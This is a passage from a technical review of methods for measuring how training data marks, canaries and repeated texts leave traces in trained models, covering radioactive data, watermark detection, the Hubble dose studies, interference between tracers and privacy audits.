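A statistical mark leaves a detectable trace in the trained model and does not depend on repeating anything. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) made tiny changes to photographs so that a classifier trained on them would carry such a trace, and called the marked images "isotopes". They gave each class of images its own mark, which made the mark slightly useful for recognising the class. An ordinary image watermark would not work, because a network ignores patterns that don't help it classify images.

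An image classifier of this type has two parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of *d* numbers, its features. The final layer holds a list of *d* weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the results, and the class with the highest score wins. Both lists can be treated as directions in a space with *d* dimensions. The method then works as follows:

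1. For each class, the researcher draws a random direction *u* of length 1 and keeps it secret.
2. Using an existing network, the researcher adjusts the pixels of some images in the class so that their features move along *u*. A limit on how far any pixel can change keeps the mark invisible, and the labels stay correct.
3. Someone trains a new classifier on a mixture of marked and unmarked images. The marked images of a class all lean towards *u*, so training pulls that class's weights *w* towards *u* as well.
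4. The researcher measures the alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, cos(*u*, *w*) = (*u* · *w*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*w*‖).
5. The researcher compares this cosine with its distribution for random directions, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/*d*. The p-value is the probability of a cosine at least this high if *w* has nothing to do with *u*.
6. Fisher's method combines the p-values of all *k* classes into one number, Z = −2 Σ ln *p*ᵢ. Without marked data, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value for the whole dataset.

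For example, ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 512 features. The cosine with a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. A cosine of 0.1 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. Combining classes makes much weaker alignment detectable. If there is no mark, the average cosine over 1,000 classes has a standard deviation of 0.0014. An average of 0.01 would be about seven standard deviations above zero.

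A network trained from scratch learns its own features, which may not correspond to those of the network used to make the marks. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore ran unmarked images through both networks, fitted a linear map between the two sets of features by least squares, and used it to translate the new classifier's weights before measuring the cosines.

In a test of the method on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, 1% of the images were marked, or about 13 per class on average. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on this data gave a p-value below 0.0001. Marking the images changed its accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points, about as much as accuracy varies between ordinary training runs. Two existing networks that had not trained on marked images gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as expected from a sound test.

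The result at 1% depends on how the network is trained. The successful run used random crops of each image. With a fixed centre crop, the p-value at 1% was about 0.22, which is no evidence of marking, and it fell below 0.0001 only when 5% of the images were marked. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that different crops of a marked image act like different images in training, while the mark shifts them all in the same direction. The marks also worked on other kinds of network, but the strength of the evidence varied. At 1%, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50 and about 0.007 for VGG-16.

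A researcher without access to the weights can check whether the model has a lower loss on marked images than on unmarked ones. That test needed about 20% of the data to be marked.

Removing duplicates doesn't affect these marks, because the images all differ, and a check for wrong labels would find nothing. But Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that whoever trains the model doesn't look for a mark. They concede that analysing the network's features would probably reveal the mark's direction.

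They also tried the simpler approach of blending a fixed pattern of random noise into the images of a class. The trained network was more confident on images with the pattern about 90% of the time. But any similar noise had the same effect, so a positive result could not show that the network had trained on their particular pattern.

### Watermarked text and noisy embeddings

Text offers less room for invisible changes because every token is visible. A language model can still leave a statistical mark in the text it generates without readers noticing. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary to label "green", and the model slightly raises the probability of green tokens. Marked text therefore contains more green tokens than the roughly 50% found in unmarked text.

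A second model that trains on this text may pick up a slight preference for green tokens. Suppose it chooses them 52% of the time over 10,000 suitable predictions. With no preference, the count would have a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25) = 50. A count of 5,200 is four standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.00003. This calculation treats the predictions as independent, so the researcher must count each combination of tokens only once. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) reported a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked and they had access to the model's weights.

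Another mark leaves the text unchanged. For *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers added random noise to the token embeddings of selected training passages during pretraining and saved the noise. They adapted this method, the Gaussian watermark, from 2025 work by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

To test for a given noise vector *w*, they computed the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the passage's clean embeddings, which gives the direction in which a small change to the embeddings would raise the loss fastest. The test statistic is

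x = (*g* · *w*) / (σ ‖*g*‖)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, 0.075 in this run. If the model never trained on *w*, then *w* is independent of *g*. The component of the noise along any fixed direction has standard deviation σ, so *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on *w* shifts the mean by some amount μ. If the researcher accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33. A shift of 1 would then catch about 9% of the marked passages, and a shift of 2 about 37%.

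The test detected marked passages more often than chance throughout training, and it worked better for noise added later in the run. For items that appeared only once, the Gaussian watermark gave a stronger signal than a rare one-token canary, and a membership test on dialogues without a canary found nothing.

The two methods used different texts and different tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tracer. The Gaussian test needs the saved noise and the model's gradients, whereas the other test needs only the loss. The noise is added after the text has been converted to numbers, so no text filter can remove it. But only someone who controls the training run can add it, so the method is suitable for auditing one's own model but useless to an author whose work others have scraped.

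### Influence without an account of storage

A detected mark is strong evidence that the marked data influenced the model, if the researcher drew the mark at random and chose the test in advance. It does not show whether the model stored a text, a fact or a rule. In the image experiments, a class's weights lean towards *u* because many images of that class share a small shift in their features. The network can learn this shift without being able to reconstruct any of the images. Similarly, a language model can prefer green tokens without remembering any sentence. The test at x = 4 in the four-point example had the same weakness, because the tracer changed both models' predictions equally.

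The influence can also be indirect. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the outputs of one trained on marked images. When 2% of the original images were marked, the second network also tested positive, with a p-value below 0.001. A Gaussian watermark can be more specific, because each marked passage has its own noise. But a positive test for one passage doesn't show whether the model could quote it or answer a question about it.

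## Set how often, when and alongside what the tracer appears

The same four-digit code can leave a strong trace in a model or none. The result depends on how often the code appears, when in training it appears, how far apart the appearances are, and which other tracers are in the data. A researcher who varies one of these without holding the others fixed may misread its effect.

### Hubble: random doses in pretraining

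In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned how many times each added text appeared in a set of pretraining runs, to separate the effect of repetition from that of the kind of text. (This is a different Wei from the one who led the study of English verbs.) Their core suite has eight models, one for every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion weights), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The "standard" version is filtered web text. The "perturbed" version is the same text in almost the same order, with book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and questions from well-known tests inserted.

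Wei and colleagues prepared the perturbed data in three steps:

1. They searched the web text for material that matched the texts they planned to insert. For longer texts, they deleted the matching documents, 7,540 in all, or less than 0.002% of the collection. A short test question may match many documents by coincidence, so in that case they dropped the question instead.
2. They assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Smaller sets of texts used only 0, 1, 16 and 256.
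3. They spliced each copy into the gap between two documents, with the usual end-of-document markers around it. No copy was split across two training sequences, and no sequence received more than one.

The first step makes the doses accurate, and the second makes the groups comparable because, apart from chance differences, passages with 16 copies differ from passages with none only in the number of copies. Texts assigned 0 copies are called zero-dose items. The researcher makes them in the same way as the tracers and chooses at random which texts to leave out of training.

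The copies add up to 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger. Higher doses went to fewer texts. For every text with 256 copies there were roughly 2 with 64, 5 with 16, 10 with 4, 10 with 1 and 28 with none. The 256-copy texts still make up about half of all copies. Wei and colleagues could use small groups at high doses because a model's behaviour varies little between texts it has memorised strongly.

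### Dose

In the Hubble model with 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, texts inserted once were almost undetectable, while those inserted 64 times were clearly detectable. The table gives the AUC of a loss-based membership test that compares inserted texts with texts that were not inserted, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
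|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Invented biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The number of copies at which memorisation appears to begin depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss differed significantly at four copies, but exact recovery showed a difference only at 16 or more.

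Exposure can rise much more steeply with dose during fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic, using the Banking77 dataset. Each of 64 canaries added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code to one of these questions. Here and in their other experiments on dose, placement and surrounding canaries, the input hid the code during training. Median exposure was 0.98 without canaries in the data, 3.95 at dose 4, 8.90 at dose 8 and 13.29, the maximum, at dose 16. When Qwen3-14B was trained to answer questions about financial tables, its median was only 2.46 at dose 16 but reached the maximum at dose 32. The models, tasks and learning rates all differ, so neither threshold carries over to another training run.

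As with the Penn Treebank canary, a code could rank first without the model generating it exactly. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which reads images as well as text, to locate buttons and fields in screenshots. When the true code appeared 16 times in the training data, it ranked first in 199 of 216 measurements, but the model generated it exactly in only 73.

When the training budget is fixed, every extra tracer replaces an ordinary example, so raising the dose also reduces the amount of ordinary training data. In the screenshot task this hardly matters at low doses. At dose 128, however, canaries made up 46% of all training examples, so the resulting model differs from one trained almost entirely on the real task.

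The size of the training set matters as well as the number of copies. On nearly all of Hubble's tests, memorisation grew more slowly with the number of copies in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that a text's relative frequency determines the risk. Their comparison supports the direction of the effect, but two training-set sizes are not enough to establish that only the ratio matters, which would mean that five copies in the larger set have the same effect as one in the smaller. The larger set also puts more distance between copies and adds many more gradient steps after each one.

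A researcher can also adjust the dose during training according to how much the model has learned. *Train Once, Answer All* did this in one experiment with texts about invented people and things. Every 1,000 gradient steps, a program measured the probability that the model gave to the invented facts, compared it with a target, and raised or lowered the number of texts to insert next. The final probability was 0.05 against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. Researchers can use this method to find how much repetition a model needs to learn something during a particular run. It can't replace random doses, because the facts that are hardest to learn will receive the most copies, and a naive comparison would then make repetition look useless.

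### Placement and forgetting

A model can forget a tracer as later gradient steps change its weights. To measure this, Wei and colleagues trained six more Hubble models, each with 1 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens and confined the inserted texts to one half or one quarter of the run. When all the insertions fell in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them. Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) showed that it had memorised texts and then lost them once the insertions stopped. When the insertions fell in the last quarter, the model memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose insertions were spread over the whole run.

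*Train Once, Answer All* also reports forgetting. The researchers inserted the correct answers to test questions into the pretraining data and compared the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on similar ones they had left out. By the end of training, four repetitions had raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and 144 had raised it by 19. They also tracked individual batches of ordinary text. The probability the model assigned to a batch jumped just after the gradient step that used it, and much of the gain then disappeared.

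Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, based on their timing runs. Schwarzschild and colleagues found partial support for this in their fine-tuning experiments. They showed Qwen3-1.7B the same 64 email canaries eight times each, with the same relative spacing, in either the first or the last fifth of training. Later placement raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. In the financial-table task, they placed half the canaries early and half late, then swapped the halves in a second run. Late placement raised exposure for 87 of 96 canaries. When placed early, the canaries stayed near the chance exposure level of 1, even though each appeared 16 times.

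All these fine-tuning runs used a constant learning rate. Many training runs use cosine decay, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Switching to cosine decay reversed the result on Banking77. The table gives median exposure at dose 8.

| Placement | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
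| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The learning rates may explain this. The constant rate was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the cosine schedule started at 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the cosine schedule ends at zero, its average is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ in the first fifth of training, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the middle fifth and 0.16 × 10⁻⁶ in the last. The two schedules therefore have the same average rate in the middle fifth, where they also give nearly the same exposure. In the last fifth, the steps under cosine decay are so small that eight appearances of the tracer have almost no effect.

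Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the two schedules have different peaks, so this comparison does not isolate the shape of the schedule. Under cosine decay, the order of early and middle placement also varied between repetitions. Their screenshot experiments are a better test because both schedules had the same peak and the same warm-up, a short initial period in which the rate rises to its peak. Late placement again raised exposure under the constant rate and lowered it under cosine decay, in all four models and with every random seed. It still lowered exposure under cosine decay when they measured each group 16 to 23 steps after its last appearance, so that early and late canaries had the same time to fade.

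Hubble also used cosine decay, yet there the late insertions left the strongest trace. A rough calculation shows how both results could hold. Suppose that an appearance leaves a trace proportional to the learning rate η at that step, and that later steps wear it away at a speed proportional to their own learning rates:

trace = η × exp(−*c* × sum of the learning rates of all later steps)

Here *c* measures how quickly the model forgets. With a constant learning rate, later appearances always leave a stronger trace, because fewer steps follow them. With a cosine schedule that falls to zero, the learning rate a tenth of the way through training is about 40 times the rate nine tenths of the way through. An appearance at the earlier point therefore leaves a stronger trace than one at the later point, unless later training shrinks the earlier trace more than about 40-fold.

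Hubble's learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak. The rate in the middle of the first quarter of training was about seven times the rate in the middle of the last, so a sevenfold loss through forgetting was enough to make late placement stronger. Training also ran for 48,000 gradient steps, against 313 on Banking77, which left far more time for forgetting. Neither study measured *c*, so this remains a possible explanation. The two studies also used different texts and tests.

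The recommendation to put sensitive data early should therefore apply only to some training runs. It fits Hubble's long pretraining runs, but following it on Banking77 with cosine decay would have raised median exposure from 1.32 to 8.76. Even in Hubble, the finding that early texts were forgotten comes from basic tests, which Wei and colleagues describe as lower bounds on what a model has memorised.

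In the screenshot task, Schwarzschild and colleagues included each of 72 canaries twice, varying the gap between appearances (16, 63 or 125 gradient steps) and the time of the last appearance (three options). With cosine learning-rate decay, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had higher median exposure with the widest gap than with the narrowest at all three times for the last appearance. A wider gap also puts the first appearance earlier, when the learning rate is higher, so the result does not show that spacing alone raises exposure.

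### Do tracers affect one another?

Most tracer experiments plant many tracers in one run, because a separate run for each would cost too much. This assumes that interference, a change in one tracer's measured memorisation caused by the others, is small. The evidence for this assumption is mixed.

Two pretraining studies found little interference between experiments that shared a training run. Wei and colleagues trained three more models with 1 billion weights, each with inserted texts from only one of Hubble's three areas: copyright, privacy or test questions. Each behaved on its own area like the model trained on all three. *Train Once, Answer All* combined ten experiments in one run, including canaries, invented facts, arithmetic problems and hidden trigger phrases. These changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data, and the run reproduced the main findings of five earlier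 studies. The experiments also had little effect on the model's general ability. It answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated test questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for a model trained on the same data in the same order without the experiments.

In fine-tuning, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary's exposure depended heavily on how often the other canaries appeared. When all 64 Banking77 canaries appeared four times, their median exposure was 3.36. When only a quarter appeared four times and the rest appeared 16, 32 or 64 times, the median for the four-appearance canaries reached the maximum of 13.29. They rotated the doses over four runs, so the same canaries received every dose. A researcher who used the mixed design would conclude that four appearances are enough for a code to rank first, while one who used the single-dose design would find only a moderate signal.

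The mixed runs in this comparison contained higher-dose canaries and also more canary examples overall, 1,856 instead of 256, which raised canaries from 2.6% to 18.6% of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that the result does not isolate an interaction between canaries. Two of their other experiments come closer to doing so.

An experiment on the screenshot task kept a group of low-dose canaries and their positions in training fixed, while replacing 336 ordinary examples with canaries that each appeared 8 or 16 times. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median exposure of the fixed canaries rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for those that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the maximum of 14.29 for those that appeared twice. But in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the median for canaries that appeared once fell slightly, from 2.43 to 2.03. Exact recovery of canaries that appeared once or twice did not improve in any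 of the four models.

The cleanest experiment changed only the order of the examples. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two groups of 64 email canaries, each with dose 8. The measured group always made its last appearances about 95% of the way through training, while the other group finished at about 90% in one condition and 99% in the other. When the other group finished first, exposure was higher for 86% of the measured canaries, with a median increase of 4.77. In runs without the other group, exposure fell in between. Earlier canaries may therefore strengthen later ones, later canaries may weaken earlier ones, or both.

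Earlier canaries might help the model memorise later ones by teaching it the format, with a code after each signature. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this by replacing the 64 repeated canaries in the other group with 512 different ones that appeared once each. The measured group's median exposure was 7.21 when the repeated group came before it, 1.91 with no other group and 1.16 with the 512 single appearances. Training on 512 examples of the format therefore did not help by itself, but each condition was run only once, and the experiment does not show what the repetition added.

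### Testing for dependence before the main run

*Train Once, Answer All* proposes a way to look for such effects before an expensive run. It starts from a definition. Let *Y*ᵢ be the measured outcome of experiment *i*, for example the accuracy on its test questions. The experiments are independent if *Y*ᵢ has the same probability distribution whether experiment *i* runs alone or with any selection of the others. Checking every selection would take an impossible number of pretraining runs, since ten experiments allow 1,024 combinations. The method, continual pretraining dependence testing (CPDT), approximates the most important comparisons with short runs:

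1. Take a checkpoint from the middle of a comparable training run. The researchers used OLMo-2-1B after 210 billion tokens.
2. Choose one number to measure the outcome of each experiment.
3. Continue training from the checkpoint for a few steps, with about 1% of the data replaced by the data of a single experiment *j*.
4. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments on the resulting model, and subtract their values without any experimental data. This gives the effect of experiment *j* on every outcome.
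5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each experiment, and arrange the effects in a square table with a row for each experiment's data and a column for each outcome. The diagonal holds each experiment's effect on its own outcome. Significant values elsewhere in the table are signs of dependence.
6. Continue training once more from the checkpoint with the data of all the experiments together. If they are independent, each outcome should change by about as much as on the diagonal.

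The researchers first tried the method on a case where they expected dependence. They trained the checkpoint on the answers to one standard test and measured its accuracy on others. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of the same kind. Many other off-diagonal values were also large, but for the ten experiments they were all small and none was significant. The researchers exclude the verbatim completion experiment from this conclusion because they consider the method unsuitable for it.

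A clean table is useful evidence, but it does not rule out all interference. Short training from one checkpoint can miss effects that build up over a long run or depend on the order of the data. The final step would catch many effects that arise only in combination, but not two effects that cancel each other out. CPDT compares whole experiments, so it cannot detect interference among the tracers within one experiment.

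### What might explain the disagreement

| | Hubble | *Train Once, Answer All* | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | pretraining | pretraining | fine-tuning |
| Share of tracer data | 0.08% of tokens in the models compared | 1.8% of tokens | 2.6% or 18.6% of examples on Banking77 |
| What the researchers varied | texts from other areas | data from other experiments | other canaries of the same form |
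| Interference found | little | no significant effect | often large |

The share of tracer data may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. In the experiment that changed only the order of two groups, canaries made up 1,024 of 66,176 examples, or about 1.5%. That is close to the 1.8% in *Train Once, Answer All*, yet the order still made a large difference. Fine-tuning may matter more, because a few hundred or a thousand gradient steps leave less time for such effects to fade.

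Similarity between tracers is the most plausible explanation. The fine-tuning canaries all required the model to link an invented name or a screenshot to a random code, so training on some could easily affect others. A passage from a novel has much less in common with a multiple-choice question. The dependence between the two ARC tests also supports this explanation. None of the three studies tested it directly by varying only the tracers' similarity while keeping their number and placement fixed.

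If similarity is the cause, the studies do not contradict each other, because the pretraining studies never removed the similar tracers. Each of Hubble's single-area models was still trained on that area's texts at every dose. Hubble's invented biographies follow one template, so the biographies repeated 256 times may have helped the model memorise those repeated four times. Hubble's dose results are sound for the mixture of texts that Wei and colleagues inserted, but a biography inserted four times without the others might be memorised less strongly.

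### A worked design

Suppose a company wants to know how dose and placement affect the memorisation of codes in its email-polishing model. It fine-tunes on 64,000 examples in batches of 64, which makes 1,000 gradient steps. Tracers replace ordinary examples, and the drafts do not show the codes. A reasonable design would be:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Tracers | 128 invented employees with random four-digit codes, split at random into halves A and B |
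| Zero-dose items | the half left out of training, so 64 in each run |
| Dose | 1, 4 or 16, the same for all tracers in a run |
| Placement | evenly spaced within the first or the last fifth of the run, the same for all tracers in a run |
| Learning rate | the schedule that the company normally uses |
| Seeds | six for each combination of dose and placement, three with half A in training and three with half B |

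This takes 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 runs. Using one dose and one placement per run prevents high-dose tracers from raising the results for low-dose ones, and early tracers from raising the results for late ones. At dose 16, the tracers fill 1,024 examples. That is 1.6% of the whole run but 8% of the fifth where they appear, which is a reason not to plant many more.

The zero-dose items serve as a check on the measurement. By chance, their median exposure should be about 1, and about 8 of the 64 should reach 3 or more. If they score much higher, the model or the scoring program is getting information about the codes from somewhere other than the planted emails.

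The company needs several seeds because the 64 tracers in a run share one set of weights and so are not independent repetitions. It can pair each early run with a late run that has the same dose, half, seed and order of ordinary examples. If placement had no effect, the chance that all six pairs would differ in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With three pairs it would be 25%.

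Twelve more runs can test for interference. In each, the company places dose-4 tracers in the middle fifth of training and adds 32 other employees at dose 16. These employees appear in the fifth before the tracers in six runs and in the fifth after them in the other six. Both sets of runs contain the same examples. If the tracers' exposure differs between the two sets, the company should expect its dose results to change with the number and timing of similar emails in its real data.

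## Estimate what the model would have done without the tracer

To measure what a tracer contributed, a researcher has to estimate what the model would have done without it. Suppose a model ends an email from the invented employee Noel Adler with "Please let me know if you have any questions" and his code, 2893, both of which were in the planted training email. Without that email, the model might well have written the polite phrase, but almost certainly not the code.

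### Counterfactual memorisation

The most direct method is to train models both ways. Counterfactual memorisation is the average performance on an example by models trained with it, minus that of models trained without it:

mem(*x*) = E[L(A(S), *x*)] − E[L(A(S′), *x*)]

Here A is the training procedure, which turns a dataset into a model. S is a random subset of the data that contains the example *x*, and S′ is a random subset that does not. L measures performance on *x*, for instance the share of attempts in which the model reproduces it exactly. E is an average over the choice of subset and the randomness of training, such as the initial weights.

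With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Text | Recovered by models trained with it | Recovered by models trained without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrase | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Random code | 0.90 | about 0 | about 0.90 |

A test that used only models trained with the texts would make the phrase look slightly better memorised than the code. The difference between models trained with and without the texts shows that the planted copy of the phrase contributed almost nothing.

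Zhang and colleagues introduced this definition for language models in 2023, building on Feldman and Zhang's 2020 work on image classifiers. Its main drawback is the computation it needs, since leaving out one example at a time means training a new model for every example. Training on random subsets takes less computation, because the same models can be used to test every example. If each subset contains half the data, about half the models will have trained on any given example.

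Even so, the comparison needs many models. Suppose about half the models in each group reproduce *x*. With 20 models, 10 in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' rates is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or 0.22. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 400 models. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, one training run for a model with 1.6 billion weights took 8 days on an H100, a standard AI chip. At that rate, 400 runs would take 3,200 chip-days, for a model that is small by current standards. A model trained on half the data may also memorise differently from the one a company releases.

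### Random inclusion in a single run

A researcher who plants many tracers can estimate their average effect from one model. A coin toss decides whether each tracer goes into the training data or stays out as a zero-dose item. The difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the tracers' average counterfactual memorisation. Hubble's random assignment of doses follows the same principle. The method gives no estimate for any single tracer, since the model trained either with it or without it. The left-out items' scores also come from a model that trained on the included tracers, so interference between tracers can distort the result.

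Steinke and colleagues turned this design into a formal test in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023):

1. Toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Compute a score for every canary, such as its exposure.
4. Guess "included" for a fixed number of the highest scores and "left out" for a fixed number of the lowest. Make no guess about the rest.
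5. Compare the guesses with the coin tosses.

Suppose there are 64 canaries, the researcher guesses about all of them, and 43 guesses are correct. If the model contains no information about which canaries were in its training data, each guess has a probability of one half of being right. The number of correct guesses then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4. The one-sided p-value is the probability of 43 or more:

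p = Σ C(64, *k*) / 2⁶⁴, for *k* from 43 to 64, ≈ 0.004

So 43 correct guesses are good evidence that the model retained something about the canaries, although a third of the guesses were wrong.

The 64 canaries share one set of weights, so their scores can be correlated. That was a reason to use several seeds in the worked design for dose and placement, but here one run is enough for a valid test because the randomness comes from the coin tosses. If the tosses had no effect on the model, correlated scores do not help a researcher guess them. The result applies only to that trained model, since another run could memorise more or less.

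Making fewer guesses can strengthen the evidence. Suppose 14 of the 16 most confident guesses were right, along with 29 of the other 48. The total is still 43, but 14 out of 16 on its own has a p-value of about 0.002. The researcher has to fix the number of guesses in advance, because trying several numbers and reporting the best one makes a chance result look significant.

Steinke and colleagues wanted to check claims of differential privacy, the training procedure that limits the influence of each example. The number ε measures its strength, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Under the strictest definition, the probability of a correct guess is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). With 43 correct guesses out of 64, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 0.562, so ε must be at least ln(0.562/0.438), or about 0.25. This result would be evidence against a developer's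 claim that ε was 0.1.

The reverse inference, from a low bound to strong privacy, is weaker. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the bound from this method is not tight in general, even for a procedure as simple as adding normally distributed noise, so a low bound may only reflect a weak audit.

*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant. The auditor sorts the canaries into sets of *K*, includes one from each set in the training data and guesses which one it was. A random guess is right with probability 1/*K*. If a set contains all 10,000 possible codes for one employee, a correct guess means the true code ranked first, which is the maximum exposure.

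### Comparing the tracer's prompt with other prompts

Random inclusion only works for text that the researcher could leave out. For a finished model and a passage that was already in its training data, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a measure that needs no retraining. They split a training sequence into a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*, and count it as memorised if it meets two conditions:

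P(*s* | *p*) > *m* and P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*

P(*s* | *p*) is the probability that the model continues *p* with exactly *s*. P(*s*) is the average probability of *s* after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The researcher chooses the thresholds *m* and *n*. The first condition selects suffixes the model is fairly likely to produce, and the second excludes those it would often produce anyway. For example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that is a common placeholder name.

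Suppose a name has a probability of 0.3 after its own prefix and 0.1 on average after other prefixes. The ratio of the two is 3. A random code with a probability of 0.9 after its own email and 0.0001 after other texts has a ratio of 9,000.

To validate the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose 50 pairs of a prefix and a name, retrained the model without each pair in turn, and compared the two measures on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.71, and with 50 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.83. Both measures also contain the log-probability of the suffix in the model trained on everything, so they would tend to correlate even if the rest of the ratio were uninformative. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the ratio for ranking sequences, not as a calibrated substitute.

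Tiwari and colleagues then applied the measure to two families of language models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. They conclude that these sequences were statistically common and that earlier tests had mislabelled them as memorised. The share was highest for short names, and it was still about 40% in a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data.

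These percentages depend on the threshold *n*, which was the average ratio for a handful of stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". Some of the published scores are also doubtful. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a ratio of only 3.0. The first condition for short names was a probability above 0.01, so if the suffix met it, the model would have to produce that suffix after about one in every 300 random passages. That rate is hard to believe, because few passages on the web lead up to the name of a Watergate prosecutor. The scores may be on a different scale from the one in the definition, or the estimate of P(*s*) may be too high. Until that is clear, the 55–90% range is weak evidence about how much earlier tests overcounted.

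The measure also gives up the comparison with a model that never trained on the text. It compares prompts within one model, which causes errors in both directions:

- After "January, February, March", a model will very probably write "April, May, June", but it will rarely do so after a random passage. The ratio is high, so the sequence counts as memorised, even though any model that knows the calendar would complete it. A code that the model copies from the prompt would also count as memorised.
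- If a planted sentence appears so often in training that the model starts to produce it after unrelated prompts, P(*s*) rises and the ratio falls. Heavy memorisation then looks like a common phrase.

The ratio can therefore help screen out popular names and stock phrases, but it cannot show whether the model stored the text or is applying a rule that the prefix triggers.

### Removing text and training again

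*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports a direct test on ordinary text. The researchers trained four models with the GPT-2 design on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. They then removed those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

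They repeated this with four filters. The weakest removed only exact copies of the 50 tokens. The others also removed any passage that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The table gives the share of the original completions that the retrained model still produced.

| Weights in the model | Sequences completed at first | Exact copies removed | Shared runs of 20 removed | Shared runs of 10 removed | Shared runs of 5 removed |
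|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

In the three larger models, about 40% of the completions did not depend on an exact copy. Most of these disappeared once the filter also caught shared runs of 20 tokens. That filter removed only 0.6% of the training data, so the loss of data can hardly explain the drop. The filter for runs of 5 tokens is harder to interpret because it removed 31% of the data, which could have affected the model in other ways. About 1% of the completions remained after that filter, which is more than 1,600 sequences for the model with 1.6 billion weights.

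The kinds of text that survived changed with the filter:

| Filter | Examples of surviving text |
|---|---|
| Exact copies | plant descriptions in a gardening database, pages about surnames, a standard definition of dyslexia, citations of study guides |
| Shared runs of 20 tokens | a clause of the US Constitution, Wikipedia's notice about missing sources, web pages generated from a template |
| Shared runs of 10 tokens | slide transcripts that repeat the title in the prompt, timetables, lists of chapters |
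| Shared runs of 5 tokens | the ten times table, abbreviations of US states in alphabetical order, a phrase repeated over and over |

As the filter became stricter, a larger share of the surviving texts were ones that a model can work out from a pattern. The share that an existing GPT-2 model could complete rose, as did the share that a model trained on separate web pages could complete and the share that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged to be continuations of a pattern. The researchers found no surviving text that required anything more creative than filling in a pattern or reconstructing a nearby text.

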